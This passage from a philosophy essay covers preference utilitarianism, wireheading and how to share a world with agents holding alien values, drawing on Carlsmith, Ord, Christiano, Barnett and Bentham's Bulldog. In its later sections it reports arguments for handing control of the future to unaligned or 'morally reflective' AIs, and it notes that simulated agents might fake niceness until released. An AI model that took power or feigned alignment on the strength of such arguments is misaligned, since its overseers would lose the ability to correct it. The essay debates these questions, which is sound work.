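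We might also favour the wireheads without thinking that we should maximise total preference satisfaction. Most people think that if a woman can wait a month and have a healthy child instead of a sick one, it is better to wait, even though it would be a different child. Parfit generalised this judgment to say that if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. If how well a life goes depends only on satisfying preferences, this principle supports choosing the wireheads. Someone who thinks that friendship and knowledge make a life go well can reply, as a preference utilitarian can't, that six satisfied preferences, including ones for a marriage and a career, might be worth more than ten satisfied preferences for electricity.

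In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige defends antifrustrationism, the view that satisfying a preference is exactly as good as never having it, other things being equal. He imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her wish comes true, but we don't seem to have done her any good. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he concludes that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

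This view removes the incentive to manufacture beings who are easy to please, because a thousand satisfied wireheads are no better than none. But it ranks people like us last of the three options, because we would have 400 frustrated preferences. Even if each of us had a million preferences and only one went unsatisfied, a world with 100 of us would still be worse than an empty one. Most people find it incredible that a long, happy life with one minor disappointment is worse than no life. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight published critiques of the view.

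The example of Kate may also be less general than it looks, because she gets no pleasure from the red tree. If the pill made her delighted whenever she walked past the tree, we might well have done her a favour. The wireheads do get a great deal of pleasure from their current. So Kate's example is good evidence that satisfying a newly created wish is worthless in itself, but not that a newly created life full of pleasure is worthless.

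Antifrustrationists needn't recommend that we all die. Most of us want to go on living, and killing us would frustrate that wish and many others. The wishes of living people could also change the result in Case C. Suppose 1,000 people alive today each have one preference, as strong as the others in the example, for successors like themselves. An empty world and a world of wireheads would each frustrate 1,000 preferences, while a world of people like us would frustrate only 400.

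Presentists and necessitarians would also decide Case C by the interests of people outside the new population. Presentists don't count the interests of those we might create because they don't exist yet, and necessitarians don't because they will exist only if we choose them. If either view is right, preventing human extinction matters mainly for the sake of people who are already alive or will exist anyway.

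*Actual Preferences, Actual People* (2009) gives a reason for moving in this direction. Wants belong to particular people and aren't "disembodied entities" with moral claims of their own, so a preference utilitarian should care about how those people's lives go. This makes it seem odd to produce wants in order to satisfy them, just as it would be odd to take on debts in order to repay them. But when our choice determines which people will exist, we still need to know whose lives to consider.

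Actualists count everyone who does or will exist and ignore those who merely could have existed. If we create the wireheads, actualists count their 1,000 satisfied preferences and ignore the people we could have created instead. If we create people like us, they count 600 satisfied preferences and ignore the wireheads. Either choice will look right once we have made it, so actualism doesn't help us decide beforehand.

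The view gives even stranger results if one possible population would be miserable. If we create it, its suffering counts and we have done something terrible, but if we don't, nobody exists whose suffering could explain why we were right to refrain. We obviously have a reason not to create people whose lives would be nothing but pain, and we need to be able to act on that reason before we know whether they will exist.

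### Successors who share our values

If satisfying the new population's preferences can't settle Case C, perhaps our own attachments can. In lectures given at Oxford in 2015 and in his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues that philosophers have relied too much on impartial comparisons between populations. We have other reasons to care about our successors, which come from things we already love and value. We love humanity and don't want it to end. Much of what we do, such as cancer research or writing novels, would seem less worthwhile if nobody came after us. To value something is also partly to want it to last. (He includes reciprocity too, which raises the problems we discussed earlier.)

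Scheffler calls this a conservative disposition, though he doesn't mean it politically. He borrows the idea from G. A. Cohen, who thought we have some reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. A utilitarian would destroy a thing worth five units to make room for one worth ten, but a conservative in Cohen's sense would regret the loss and might refuse. Scheffler adds that valuing something involves being attached to it, and that we can't be attached in this way to something that doesn't exist yet.

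Scheffler's view supports choosing people like us in Case C. They would carry on the friendship, music and science we are attached to, whereas wireheads would let them die out. The wireheads' higher score, 1,000 to our 600, wouldn't change this. Many people would regard the disappearance of everything they care about as a loss even if nobody was left to miss it, and Scheffler's view explains why without requiring us to solve the problems of population ethics first.

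Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler shows only that future generations already matter to us, not why they should. She also thinks it would be grotesque to dwell on how our successors make our own lives more meaningful when the welfare of quadrillions of people may be at stake. Scheffler could reply that our attachments give us real reasons, just as friendship gives someone a reason to help a friend. But people can be attached to bad things. Slave owners wanted successors who would preserve slavery, and we are glad that they didn't get them. So we need some reason beyond a generation's attachment to something to think it is worth preserving.

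We can universalise the principle that we may choose successors who share our values. Wireheads may then choose successors who share theirs, and both sides can accept this as long as neither chooses for the other. The principle doesn't help us in Case B, though, because the future wireheads will exist and want the fuel, even though they won't continue anything we love. Our attachments may reasonably guide whom we create, but they are a poor reason for ignoring someone who will exist anyway. Scheffler can agree, because he doesn't deny that we also have reasons of ordinary beneficence.

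### Parfit's addictive drug

In Case D, the person whose preferences we might change already exists. Parfit (1984) discusses a simpler example in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Someone offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections won't give you any pleasure, but you will have a lifetime's supply, so you can satisfy the desire at once.

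If we judge a life by adding up its satisfied desires, this is a very good offer, because injections at a strength of ten per morning would add 3,650 units a year. Parfit thinks we would rightly refuse it, and he suggests looking instead at global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one considered as a whole. You may satisfy a strong local desire every morning and still prefer, globally, a life without the addiction. Similarly, he thinks someone might reasonably prefer fifty superb years to an endless life that was always just worth living, even though the endless life could contain more total satisfaction.

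This theory matters in practice because governments are beginning to use life satisfaction surveys to allocate resources. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories on which well-being is satisfaction with one's life overall always give the same results as Parfit's global theory, and may be the same theory. An addict who hated her addiction might give her life a low score even though her desire for the drug was satisfied every morning, while a contented wirehead would presumably give its life ten out of ten.

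Global preferences don't settle Case D, because our choice can change them too. The woman who loves ordinary life now has a global preference to stay off the wire, but if the wireheads convert her, she will have a global preference to stay on it. The theory protects us from a drug that leaves our view of our lives intact, but not from one that also changes that view.

In Case D, the woman will approve of whatever happens to her. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers the reverse problem, where you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry and to be married if you stay single. In both cases, we are trying to judge a choice by preferences that depend on that choice.

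Bykvist thinks the problem is worse than this. If your desires determine what is good for you and your preferences determine what is better for you, the two can contradict each other. For example, you might quite like being married but think you would like single life more, when in fact you would loathe it. If we judge each life by how you would feel while living it, marriage is good for you and single life is bad for you, but single life is better for you if we go by your preference while married. Something bad for you can't be better for you than something good. To avoid this contradiction, we have to say more about which of your possible attitudes set the standard.

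### Converting someone who refuses

The wireheads who want to convert the woman can appeal to how long she would hold each preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it matters how many people have a preference, it seems arbitrary to ignore how long each of them has it. We could then divide a person's life into time slices and count how many have each preference. If the woman has dreaded the wire for forty years and the machines would keep her happy on it for four hundred, the slices that favor the wire would outnumber those that oppose it by ten to one. This is a strange way to settle the question, because the slices that favor the wire will exist only if she is converted.

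In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules builds on an example of Richard Arneson's to explain what has gone wrong. Arneson is happily married to Sam, loves his friends and enjoys philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of these and want only to read about science, which would satisfy him even more for the rest of his life. He has no false beliefs, and his life is already very good. Suppose he doesn't want the pill. If only satisfaction matters for his welfare, taking it would still be better for him, and in principle we might have to force him to.

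St. Jules argues that the pill would be worse for Arneson because it is worse according to the attitudes he has now and would keep without it. If we force him to take it, we act against his wishes at the time, even though he will approve later. If we leave him alone, we act as he wishes throughout, because he never acquires the attitudes that would have favoured the pill. The same is true of the woman in Case D, and the argument doesn't depend on whether life on the wire is any good.

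We do sometimes override people's wishes for their own good, as when a child refuses a vaccination. St. Jules thinks this can be justified when someone neglects attitudes that they have or will have anyway. The child will dislike being seriously ill whether or not we vaccinate her. The woman isn't neglecting any such attitude, since she will love the wire only if somebody connects her. The same is true of a wirehead in Case A that would want ordinary life only after we disconnected it. A human drug addict is often different, because he may miss his children and hate his cravings while he is still taking the drug.

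One could instead say that conversion would be better for the woman but that we have a duty not to manipulate people. St. Jules finds this unsatisfying because a duty not to manipulate her ourselves doesn't automatically give us a reason to stop others from doing it. If conversion really were better for her, we might even hope they succeeded. Another response is that her two sets of attitudes are too different to compare. Arneson thought that if a friend accidentally took such a pill, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then we would have no reason, for the woman's sake, to keep the pill from her, which seems wrong.

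St. Jules prefers a preference-affecting view, which favours satisfying preferences but is neutral about creating new preferences that will be satisfied. It treats preferences within a life the way person-affecting views treat people. If creating a happy person can't make up for killing someone, then giving a woman a new craving and satisfying it shouldn't make up for destroying her love of her sister. A utilitarian treats the original person or attitude as replaceable in both cases, and St. Jules regards killing and replacing people as a more extreme form of changing their attitudes.

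The comparison with killing is useful but too strong if we take it literally. The converted woman might still remember her childhood and recognise her sister's face. People also change gradually, and nobody thinks a teenager dies when she stops wanting to be a ballerina. A strict preference-affecting view even has difficulty explaining why we should introduce children to music they will come to love. A defender of the view could appeal to the children's existing desire to enjoy themselves, but the wireheads could defend the current in the same way. Case D seems objectionable because of the combination of how much would change, how little of it she would have chosen, and her refusal.

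A compromise would give new preferences some weight but less than existing ones. Suppose converting the woman would set back her present attachments by 50 units and benefit her new ones by 200. If we counted new preferences at a fifth of their strength, the gain would count as only 40, and we should leave her alone. A gain of 300 would count as 60, and we should convert her. St. Jules mentions a view of this kind and rejects it because it still lets us impose a change on someone if the benefit is large enough.

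Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, shows why we shouldn't condemn every attempt to change what people want. If your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will fix, it seems right to encourage an interest in painting or sport. A couple who can afford only one honeymoon may also be happier if one of them comes to share the other's taste for mountains. But Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes us want whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, the machine would make us want that to be true. Preference utilitarianism seems to require us to plug everyone into it.

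One objection is that most people also have a second-order preference, which is a preference about their own preferences, that nobody change their preferences in this way. Zinke replies that the machine can remove the second-order preference first. If a person wants nobody to interfere with this very want, the machine can't avoid frustrating it, but one frustrated preference won't outweigh all the satisfied ones. Zinke suggests that we satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when we can't satisfy them. This rule is sensible, but a preference utilitarian has no reason to accept it. Its appeal seems to come from respect for people's autonomy, which is a different value from the amount of satisfaction in the world.

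Respect for autonomy also explains why later gladness isn't consent. Consent is permission to act, and the woman hasn't given it. Her gladness might still be good evidence that we benefited her if she judged the result by standards she already had, as a patient does when she wakes up free of pain after an operation she feared. But the conversion produces the standards by which she approves of it. If that kind of approval were enough, we could convert her to the wire on Monday, back to ordinary life on Tuesday and to counting blades of grass on Wednesday, since she would endorse each change once we made it.

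The online essay in favour of bliss from the first section would let an AI change the preferences of anyone who objects. Its author thinks that what we enjoy about exploring and creating is just another pleasure, which the AI could produce more efficiently by stimulating the brain directly. In the most popular reply, a commenter asked why we should create a world we don't value merely because we would value it once we were in it. Another commenter described a man about to fall off a cliff. He wants his friend to satisfy her desire to save him by pulling him back, not by letting him fall and altering her brain so that she believes she saved him.

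A defender of wireheading answered that we know what we value only because our brains approve of it, so we might as well make them approve as much as possible. But this confuses approving of something with wanting the feeling of approval. The friend on the cliff wants the man to live, and the feeling would be no use to her if he died. Critics of the essay make a good case against converting people by force, but some also suggest that nothing can be valuable unless we value it. One of the essay's defenders reasonably objected that agony would be bad even for someone whose brain made him value it.

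People might also end up on the wire without anyone overriding their wishes. Suppose the woman agrees to try a very weak current for a minute, likes it slightly more than she expected, and agrees to a little more each month until she wants nothing else. A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* feared that an AI that kept satisfying our changing preferences would lead us all to the wire this way, and compared it to heroin. Another was more hopeful about people who could control their desires. Bookshops sell far more advice on resisting temptation than on learning to be content with being fat or poor, which suggests many of us would use such control to move away from the wire. If the woman knows where the first minute is likely to lead, she can refuse it for the same reason she refuses the wire. If the people offering it know and she doesn't, they should tell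 her before she agrees.

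## Sharing a world with agents whose values stay different

A disagreement about values ends if one side converts the other. Otherwise it may last forever, and both sides need a way to live with it. Much of the recent discussion of this problem concerns the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Like the wirehead, it has a single aim that most of us don't care about, but it would also want to turn everything we own into paperclips.

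We could respond to an agent with such aims in at least four ways:

- We could promote its aims as if they were ours, and make paperclips with our own time and money.
- We could leave it a protected sphere, in which it makes paperclips from its own property and nobody interferes.
- We could trade with it, giving it some of what it wants in return for some of what we want.
- We could hand it the future, and let its values decide what becomes of the world.

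Accepting one of these doesn't commit us to the next. A preference utilitarian promotes the agent's aims by adding them to everyone else's, but will take its wire away if that raises the total. Someone can leave a neighbour in peace without wanting to do business with him. A farmer can sell wheat to the same neighbour without leaving him the farm in a will.

### Niceness and boundaries

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith argues that we should treat such an agent better than it would treat us. If we differed from Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, only in preferring happiness to paperclips, a person with enough power would also have a reason to kill everyone, since human bodies turn matter into happiness very inefficiently, but most of us don't think like that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, once asked an interviewer to imagine being trapped in a computer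 belonging to extremely slow aliens whose society includes something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that a nice person wouldn't simply slaughter all the aliens on the way out, even if he could get away with it.

On Carlsmith's account, niceness includes responding directly to what others want. The aliens' desire not to die is itself a reason not to kill them, whatever we think of how they live. A nice person still has her own aims, so she gives other agents' preferences some weight but isn't guided only by them. Carlsmith thinks we should not only avoid killing or enslaving agents like Clippy, but also help them on their own terms when we can do so easily. For example, if a wirehead's fuse blows and we have a spare, we should replace it, but we needn't spend our lives making fuses.

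Niceness also includes respect for boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a society like ours with one additional group, whose members are kind and law-abiding but spend their spare money on making paperclips. Their neighbours seem to have no grounds for complaint, since they already tolerate people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". This is close to the narrower kind of external preference that we considered leaving out of a utilitarian's total. But a boundary also limits what we may do to someone, however much good we expect to do by crossing it.

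The group might come to dominate the world without breaking any rules. Suppose its members are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and their numbers grow faster, so that after a few decades they hold most of the power. Everyone else keeps a large, secure territory, but nearly all the reachable galaxies will become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But it wouldn't be an attack on us, because the distant galaxies were never ours. We could compete for them, as one country might race another to settle empty land, but we couldn't use the violence that an invasion would justify. So we can respect these people's sphere and still strongly hope that they don't end up with most of the universe.

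Tolerance has limits when an agent's aims are abhorrent. Nobody may torture a child in his own living room, and Carlsmith thinks the same should apply to anyone who abuses a digital mind on a home computer. Unlike the paperclip makers, a sadist who wants a torture chamber or a man who demands sentient slaves needs a victim. When we stop him, we cross his boundary to protect someone else's. Carlsmith admits that this isn't neutral, because we have to rely on particular human values to decide where the boundaries go, and the slave owner won't share them.

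In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the user tailcalled doubts that we can rely on boundaries this much. Parents tell their children what to eat, send them to school and get them vaccinated. We distinguish this from abuse mainly by how much harm it does, not by whether it crosses a boundary. Neighbours block new housing to protect their sunlight, and if we counted the sunlight as part of their sphere, people who need homes would suffer. These are good objections to the hope of avoiding judgments about harm altogether. They matter less in Case A, because cutting off the current that a wirehead lives for would cross a boundary on almost any account of boundaries.

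Steven Byrnes mentions a more practical worry in the same discussion, though without endorsing it. Secure boundaries may depend on defense not being much harder than attack, which is currently true. If someone invents tiny robots that can eat through any wall anyone could build, the weak will have only the spheres that the strong choose to leave them.

Respecting boundaries may also not be enough because all the agents who care about love and joy could gradually lose their property in fair deals and die out. Nobody would have crossed a boundary, but no love or joy would be left. Carlsmith concludes that a good future also needs agents who care about such things and have enough power to keep them going.

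### Trading with people who disagree

Those agents might not need much power if they could trade. Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that people can trade because they have different moral views, not only because they have different goods or tastes. In one of his examples, Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul doesn't think animals matter, but cares a great deal about global poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as he is a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important. Gauthier's bargainers wanted to gain something for themselves, whereas here the main benefits go to animals and poor people, who take no part in the deal.

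People can trade in this way even if they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Suppose each values a dollar for their own side at 1, a dollar for the other side at −1 and a dollar for the charity Oxfam at 0.4. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| | Christopher funds gun control | Christopher gives to Oxfam |
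|---|---|---|
| Rebecca funds gun rights | 0 for each | Rebecca 1,400, Christopher −600 |
| Rebecca gives to Oxfam | Rebecca −600, Christopher 1,400 | 800 for each |

If they both fund their campaigns, the donations cancel out, whereas if they both give to Oxfam, each thinks the world is better by 800. The deal can still be worthwhile if they disagree about some of the facts. For example, if each thinks the other side's campaigners are only half as effective as their own, each expects to gain 1,000 − 500 = 500 without a deal, which is still less than 800. They should then refuse to trade only if they value a dollar for Oxfam at less than 0.25.

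Each party compares a deal with what would happen without one, and sometimes no simple deal is better for both. For example, two friends might achieve more by spending Sunday on the same cause, but each would rather work alone on their own cause than help with the other's. Ord suggests tossing a coin to choose the cause. Alternatively, the friend whose cause is chosen could redirect some charitable donations to something the other cares about.

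The main obstacle to moral trade is trust. The table shows that Rebecca would do best if Christopher gave to Oxfam while she secretly funded her campaign. Paul might eat bacon when Victoria isn't looking. Both pairs could put money aside and agree to forfeit it if they cheat, but Victoria also has to trust that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Paul himself may not know whether he was, and no contract can establish it. Moral trade does happen. During the 2000 American presidential election, websites helped supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader in different states swap votes.

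### Compromise between civilisations

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether whole societies with different values could make such deals. Suppose most people would be happy with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible, wherever it is. If the majority takes this galaxy and the utilitarians take all the others, both groups get nearly everything they want.

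People can also sometimes pursue two aims with the same resources. Hedonists who care only about bliss and philosophers who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Each side might then get 90% of what it wanted, compared with 50% if they divided the resources equally and worked separately.

Trade achieves much less if both sides value each additional galaxy as much as the last and want to use it differently. A paperclip maximiser and a utilitarian could easily be in this position, because matter that becomes a paperclip can't also become part of a happy mind. Similar values don't necessarily help. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. Nobody can worship both at once, so they have little to offer each other. Either would probably find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who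 cares mostly about the environment.

Advanced AI might solve the problem of trust by making contracts that nobody can break. Two AIs that couldn't verify each other's programs might still cooperate. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Carl Shulman suggests that they could openly build a third AI to carry out their agreement, and take turns handing it small amounts of their resources.

The ability to make firm commitments would also make threats more effective. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, while a fair trade would have left them both better off.

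Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. Suppose a unit of resources spent on deliberate cruelty does a hundred times as much harm as a unit spent on anything else does good. If 1% of the world's resources went into carrying out threats of such cruelty, the total would be 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty world. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they have to people who are more willing. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up other things, but is unsure whether everyone would accept a law against them.

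This is a good reason to establish protected spheres before trade begins. If we already prevent everyone from mistreating animals, Alice has nothing to threaten Bob with. The spheres also need protection from majorities, which might otherwise ban something they hardly care about, such as the wire, even though a minority cares about nothing else.

### Civilisations that might inherit from each other

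Trade involves giving up only part of what we have, but in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether we should ever be glad to hand over everything to an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what we want. He calls an AI a good successor if we should prefer giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

An AI can deserve sympathy without being a good successor. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary, written partly with GPT-4, on Christiano's argument, distinguishes an AI that can suffer in ways that matter morally from one whose preferences we should want it to satisfy. A wirehead deserves sympathy but would use a galaxy only to power its wire, while an AI that felt nothing might fill the galaxy with happy people. Christiano worries that we will confuse deserving sympathy with being a good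 successor, especially since companies will be able to design AIs that seem sympathetic.

He nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he gives an argument from the golden rule that runs roughly as follows:

1. We may have to choose between handing our world to an unfamiliar but decent civilisation and taking a serious risk that nobody worthwhile inherits it.
2. Elsewhere, another civilisation may face the same choice about beings like us.
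3. We would want that civilisation to hand its world to us.
4. So we should be willing to hand ours to a civilisation of that kind.

Christiano imagines creating the AI by simulating a planet like Earth, so that the two sides are as similar as possible. We would let evolution run until the simulation contained a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to risk extinction.

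A selfish civilisation could cheat by accepting somebody else's world while keeping its own. Christiano would therefore test the simulated people first, and release them only if they would hand over control in the same circumstances. He also sees a selfish reason to be generous, because we might be in such a simulation ourselves, with someone watching to see what we do.

A civilisation can pass the test without sharing our tastes. Reflective wireheads could pass it if they would give their world to people like us. But if we care about friendship and music, we gain from the arrangement only if enough other civilisations actually hand worlds to people who value them. Otherwise we would just be giving everything to the wireheads.

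Even the test may not be reliable. The commentary points out that Christiano relies heavily on the word "nice" without saying how we would measure niceness, and that a simulated civilisation might pretend to be nice until we released it. The simulated people might also suffer, so we could create much misery before finding anyone to inherit the world. Wei Dai asked whether Christiano was counting the same intuition twice, as a reason to care about aliens and as a strategy for getting good treatment from them. Christiano replied that the intuition comes before we separate the two. If it turned out to be good strategy, he would treat it as weaker evidence about what we should value.

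The version of the golden rule we adopted earlier doesn't get us to step 4. It requires us to consider the other civilisation's wish to inherit our world, but not necessarily to grant it. We would also have to consider everyone else the decision affected, including people now alive who don't want to give their world away.

### Keeping our options open

Christiano himself would rather build an aligned AI if we can, because we could then think for longer before doing anything irreversible. Wei Dai similarly argues, against Carlsmith, that if we keep control for now, we can still give it away later. Carlsmith considered a group of programmers whose AI could give them control of the future. He argued that if fairness requires them to share that control with the rest of humanity, it probably also requires them to share it with any AIs with moral standing that already live among us. Dai imagines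 that our descendants discover which moral theory is right after millions of years of work, but have already given most of the universe to agents who reject it.

Carlsmith replies that the programmers could use the same argument to keep control from everyone else. Dai answers that this would provoke conflict with people who didn't trust them, and that small groups that try to solve morality alone have a poor record. Dai also thinks there is a difference between not taking power away from people and giving AIs power they don't yet have. That seems right for AIs with no power. But if AIs already owned property and did most of the world's work, excluding them would look much more like taking something away.

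Keeping control could also mean confining AIs or rewriting their values, which we would not do to people. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten us.

### Could their future be as good as ours?

Matthew Barnett thinks that we may have less to lose by handing over the future to AIs than Christiano fears. Christiano warned against thinking of AIs as our children, because it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. Barnett quotes this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and replies that even an AI with such a goal might be conscious and enjoy achieving it. People get real satisfaction from luxury watches, although a watch is no more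 important in itself than a paperclip, and a total utilitarian shouldn't mind where the satisfaction comes from.

Barnett also doubts that unaligned AIs would be as strange as a paperclip maximiser, since they learn from huge amounts of human writing. And he thinks that AIs aligned with human preferences wouldn't necessarily create more happiness. Few people strongly want to fill the universe with happy beings, and we bring other conscious creatures into existence mostly to eat them. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI could turn out to be good, bad or roughly neutral. Aligning AI is much more clearly good for people alive today, because an unaligned AI might kill them.

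Barnett is right that an agent with peculiar aims may have a life worth living. But his argument leaves us very uncertain about which future would contain more welfare, and the difference could be huge. It also concerns which population would be better, as in Case C, so it can't show that we may sacrifice people who already exist.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* gives another argument that doesn't depend on these comparisons. Barnett strongly rejects many people's values, but he respects their autonomy and doesn't want to deny them legal rights, and he would try to treat an advanced AI the same way. This is a good argument for giving AIs a protected sphere. It would still apply if a civilisation run by AIs were much less valuable than one run by us, so we can accept it without giving them control of the future.

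### Handing decisions to wiser agents

A more recent proposal goes further than Barnett's. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than we are, as well as smarter and faster. The pseudonymous author wants these AIs to keep thinking about morality rather than preserve our present values, and to change their minds when they find good arguments, even if they reach conclusions that most of us reject.

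Bentham's Bulldog would hand most decisions over to AIs only after strong evidence that they weren't secretly pursuing other goals and were very good at philosophy. The AIs would also need stable preferences and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. One way to hand over decisions would be to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote us as their numbers grew.

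One worry is that the AIs might end up with values we find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will change anyway unless someone locks them in, and that we would be horrified if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. If there are objective moral truths, we should want the AIs to follow them. If there aren't, the AIs should compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection. For example, if half of us would end up as total utilitarians, total utilitarianism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories.

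This is reasonable as long as we can tell which AIs are wise. Bentham's Bulldog suggests we could ask professional philosophers to judge them. But a panel of reflective wireheads might choose a different AI from a panel of novelists, for the same reason they would disagree about what Parfit thinks everyone could rationally will. Bentham's Bulldog also compares handing over decisions to electing representatives. But unlike an elected government, an AI that controls everything may be impossible to remove.

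As a compromise, humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. This resembles the deal in which the utilitarians took the distant galaxies, and it gives *us* the protected sphere. It would be much easier to accept than a complete handover, provided the AIs kept the agreement and didn't do anything terrible with their share.

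### The wireheads in Case A

If we promoted the aims of the wireheads in Case A as if they were ours, we would have to do more than leave them connected. We would have to care about their electrical current as much as they do, and we might build them backup generators. Carlsmith's niceness requires much less, though we would still have to give them the spare fuse.

If we gave them a protected sphere, they would keep their machines and their current. Nobody could disconnect them out of pity or take the machines for scrap. We could still think they were wasting their lives and offer them a way out, but we would have to accept their refusal.

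We couldn't trade with the wireheads, because they have nothing to offer and already have all they want. Other people could still make deals about them. Suppose a reformer and a defender of the colony each plan to spend $1,000 on campaigning, but both would rather see the $2,000 go to a hospital. If they agree to donate the money instead, the wireheads are safe from that campaign. But someone else could demand money from the defender by threatening to shut the colony down, so the wireheads would still need a protected sphere.

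None of this gives us a reason to hand the future to the wireheads. They want only their own current, and as long as it is secure, they have no complaint if others decide what happens outside the colony. Someone who thinks a universe full of contented wireheads would be best could still argue for creating one, but the wireheads in Case A haven't asked for it.
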